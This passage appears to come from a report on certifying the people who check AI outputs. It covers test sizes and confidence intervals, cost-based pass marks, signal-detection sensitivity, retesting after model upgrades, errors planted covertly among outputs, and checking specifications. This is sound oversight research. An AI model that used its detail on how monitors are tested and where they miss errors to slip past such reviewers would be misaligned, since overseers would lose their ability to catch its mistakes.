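| 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |

If the pass mark is 75% and the test has 20 planted errors, a candidate who really catches 80% of errors would fail about one time in five, and one who catches 65% would pass about one time in four. With 100 errors, these chances fall to about 9% and 2%. Resits make a short test even less reliable, since a candidate who catches 65% and may take the 20-error test three times has a 57% chance of passing at least once. An examiner who allows resits should combine the results from all attempts instead of keeping the best one.

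Even 100 errors are too few to certify someone separately on each kind of error. If there are four kinds with 25 errors each, a candidate who catches 20 of one kind has a true detection rate between 61% and 91% for that kind. The examiner could still use the results to decide what the candidate should practise.

Certifying overseers is harder when each task is long. If reviewing a coding agent's change takes 20 minutes, a test with 500 changes would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. A test with 100 changes, half of them faulty, would take 33 hours and give an interval like the middle one in the table. That may be reasonable for someone who approves changes to a bank's payment system, but few employers would pay for it in ordinary programming. They could instead combine the results of a whole team, which would show whether the company's reviews work but would not rank individual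 reviewers.

### Scoring confidence

Candidates should also state how confident they are in each judgement. Suppose a candidate catches 80 of 100 errors and accepts 380 of 400 sound outputs, which is 92% accuracy, but reports an average confidence of 97%. The candidate is almost certainly overconfident, because luck typically changes accuracy by only about one percentage point in a test of 500 outputs.

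The size of the gap depends on what share of the outputs are wrong. With the same catch rate and false alarm rate, this person would be right about 95% of the time at work, where only 2% of outputs are wrong. The examiner should therefore tell candidates how common errors are in the test, because how confident they should be depends on it.

The certificate should separately report how confident the candidate was in their judgments on the 20 errors they missed. If they were as confident about those as about everything else, a second reader will have to check a random sample instead of the cases the overseer was unsure about.

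### Setting the pass mark

A pass mark should reflect the cost of each kind of mistake. Let e be the AI system's error rate, h the overseer's catch rate and f their false alarm rate. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, then

$$\text{cost per 1,000 outputs} = 1000\,[\,e(1-h)M + (1-e)fF\,]$$

In the table, 2% of the AI's outputs are wrong. The unit of cost is one false alarm, such as a needless second look at a scan. Costs exclude wages.

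| Overseer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Cost if a miss is 5 times as bad | Cost if 20 times | Cost if 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Ana | 60% | 1% | 50 | 170 | 810 |
| Ben | 80% | 5% | 69 | 129 | 449 |
| Cleo | 90% | 20% | 206 | 236 | 396 |

Each of the three is the best choice in one column. Cleo, who catches the most errors, would be worse than no overseer if a miss were only five times as bad as a false alarm. A pass mark based only on the catch rate would always favour her.

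Ben, however, is better than Cleo at telling right outputs from wrong ones. His sensitivity (d′) is about 2.5 and hers is about 2.1. If the hospital asked Ben to reject outputs more readily, until he too had a false alarm rate of 20%, signal detection theory predicts that he would catch 95% of errors and the cost in the last column would fall to 296. It therefore makes sense to certify people on their sensitivity and then agree with them how cautious to be, because people can change their threshold much more easily than their ability.

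Somebody still has to decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and the people affected may disagree. A patient is likely to weigh a missed bleed more heavily than a hospital manager with a long queue for the scanner would. Publishing the chosen ratio with the pass mark would at least let them argue about it openly.

### When the model changes

A certificate should expire when the provider replaces the model, because the new model's errors may be harder to see and will probably be rarer. Suppose an upgrade cuts the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. With nobody checking, the errors would do as much harm as 40 false alarms per 1,000 outputs. With Ben checking as before, the total would rise to 58, because he would still reject 5% of the sound outputs and there would be few errors for him to catch. The hospital would have to make him less suspicious,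 or have him check only the outputs most likely to be wrong.

Retesting everybody after each update would be expensive, so the hospital could first give ten certified overseers 20 different errors each from the new model, mixed with sound outputs. If the group used to catch 80% of errors and now catches 140 of the 200, or 70%, its true rate is probably between 63% and 76%, so everyone needs a new test. If it catches 160 or more, the hospital can reasonably extend the old certificates and rely on checks during daily work.

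Those checks would be errors planted among the outputs without the overseer knowing which they are, like the airports' projected threats and the Houston laboratory's invented cases. An overseer who judges 50 outputs a day for 220 days a year judges 11,000 outputs. Planting one error in every 200 outputs would provide 55 a year and raise the error rate only from about 2% to 2.5%, so the work would stay realistic. An overseer who caught 44 of the 55 would have a true catch rate of between 68% and 88%.

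The software should reveal each planted error straight away so that the overseer can learn from it, and should withdraw the error before anyone acts on it. A planted fault in a program could do real damage if it went live, so the programmers who run the test need a way to block the change even if the reviewer approves it.

### When the examiner doesn't know the answer

All of this assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong, and in some fields that is becoming harder to know. *The oversight paradox* gives the example of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Experts with PhDs answer about 65% correctly, and by 2026 the leading model scored about 94%. A panel of such experts could not write a reliable answer key for the model's remaining mistakes. If their key listed 100 errors but 10 of those were actually correct answers, a perfect overseer would score 90%, while one who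 shared the panel's misunderstandings could score 100%.

Examiners can get around part of this problem by altering correct outputs. An examiner can create an error by changing one step in a derivation known to be sound, without being able to write the derivation. In other fields, later evidence such as a patient's next scan or the outcome of a forecast can settle who was right, although the model may have been replaced by then.

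Two overseers who check the same outputs separately can also provide an estimate of how many errors they catch, without an answer key. Suppose one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24, and 18 errors are on both lists. The first person found 18 of the second person's 24, which suggests a catch rate of 75%, and therefore about 40 errors in total. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method works only if the two people miss errors independently and can confirm the ones they find. Errors that are too subtle for either of them will be missing from the estimate, and a very capable model may make mostly errors of that kind.

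A certificate for overseeing work that is beyond human experts would therefore cover only the errors that people can construct or later confirm. It could show, for example, that an overseer catches 80% of those errors, but the number of other errors would remain unknown.

### Outputs that a machine can check

For some outputs, a program can check every step so that a person doesn't have to. A proof checker tests whether each line of a mathematical proof follows from the ones before. Similar tools can prove that a computer program meets a specification, a precise description of what it should do. If one of these tools accepts a proof, it hardly matters whether a person could have followed it.

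The overseer's job is then to check the specification. Suppose a company asks for a program that sorts a list of payments by date, and the specification requires only that the dates in the result be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The overseer has to notice that the specification should also require every payment to appear in the result exactly once. In mathematics, the overseer has to check that the theorem written in the checker's language means the same as the one people wanted to prove.

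An examiner could test this by deleting a condition from some sound specifications and seeing which candidates notice. Candidates would need to know the subject well enough to say what the program is for, but might not need to read its code. Specifications are usually much shorter than the programs or proofs that satisfy them, so a test could include more of them. But much of what AI produces has no such specification. No program can prove, for example, that a summary of a patient's history is fair or that a report of abuse deserves an investigation.

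### Who gets the blame

A certificate could make it easier to blame overseers for failures they had little chance of preventing. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. After an accident, an employer could point to the certificate and argue that a qualified person had approved the output.

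*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, drawing on Sterz and colleagues, lists four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a risk, control over their own actions (which fatigue can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. An examination mainly tests knowledge. The employer controls most of the rest, because it sets the workload and decides whether people who stop the system get into trouble. EDPS (2026) likewise warns that the circumstances in which people oversee a system can introduce risks of their own.

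The certificate could therefore bind the employer as well. It might be valid only if the overseer reviews no more than 50 outputs a day, for example, and can reject an output without a manager's permission. A hospital that gave a certified radiologist 150 scans a day would then be using an uncertified overseer, and would be accountable for that under its duty to provide "the necessary support".

Measured error rates can also protect the overseer. An overseer who checks 11,000 outputs a year, 2% of them wrong, and catches 80% of the errors will miss about 44. A hospital that accepts the overseer's certificate knows this in advance. If one of those misses harms a patient, the miss alone does not show that the overseer was careless, and the hospital will have to explain why it considered 44 misses acceptable and what it had put in place to catch them.
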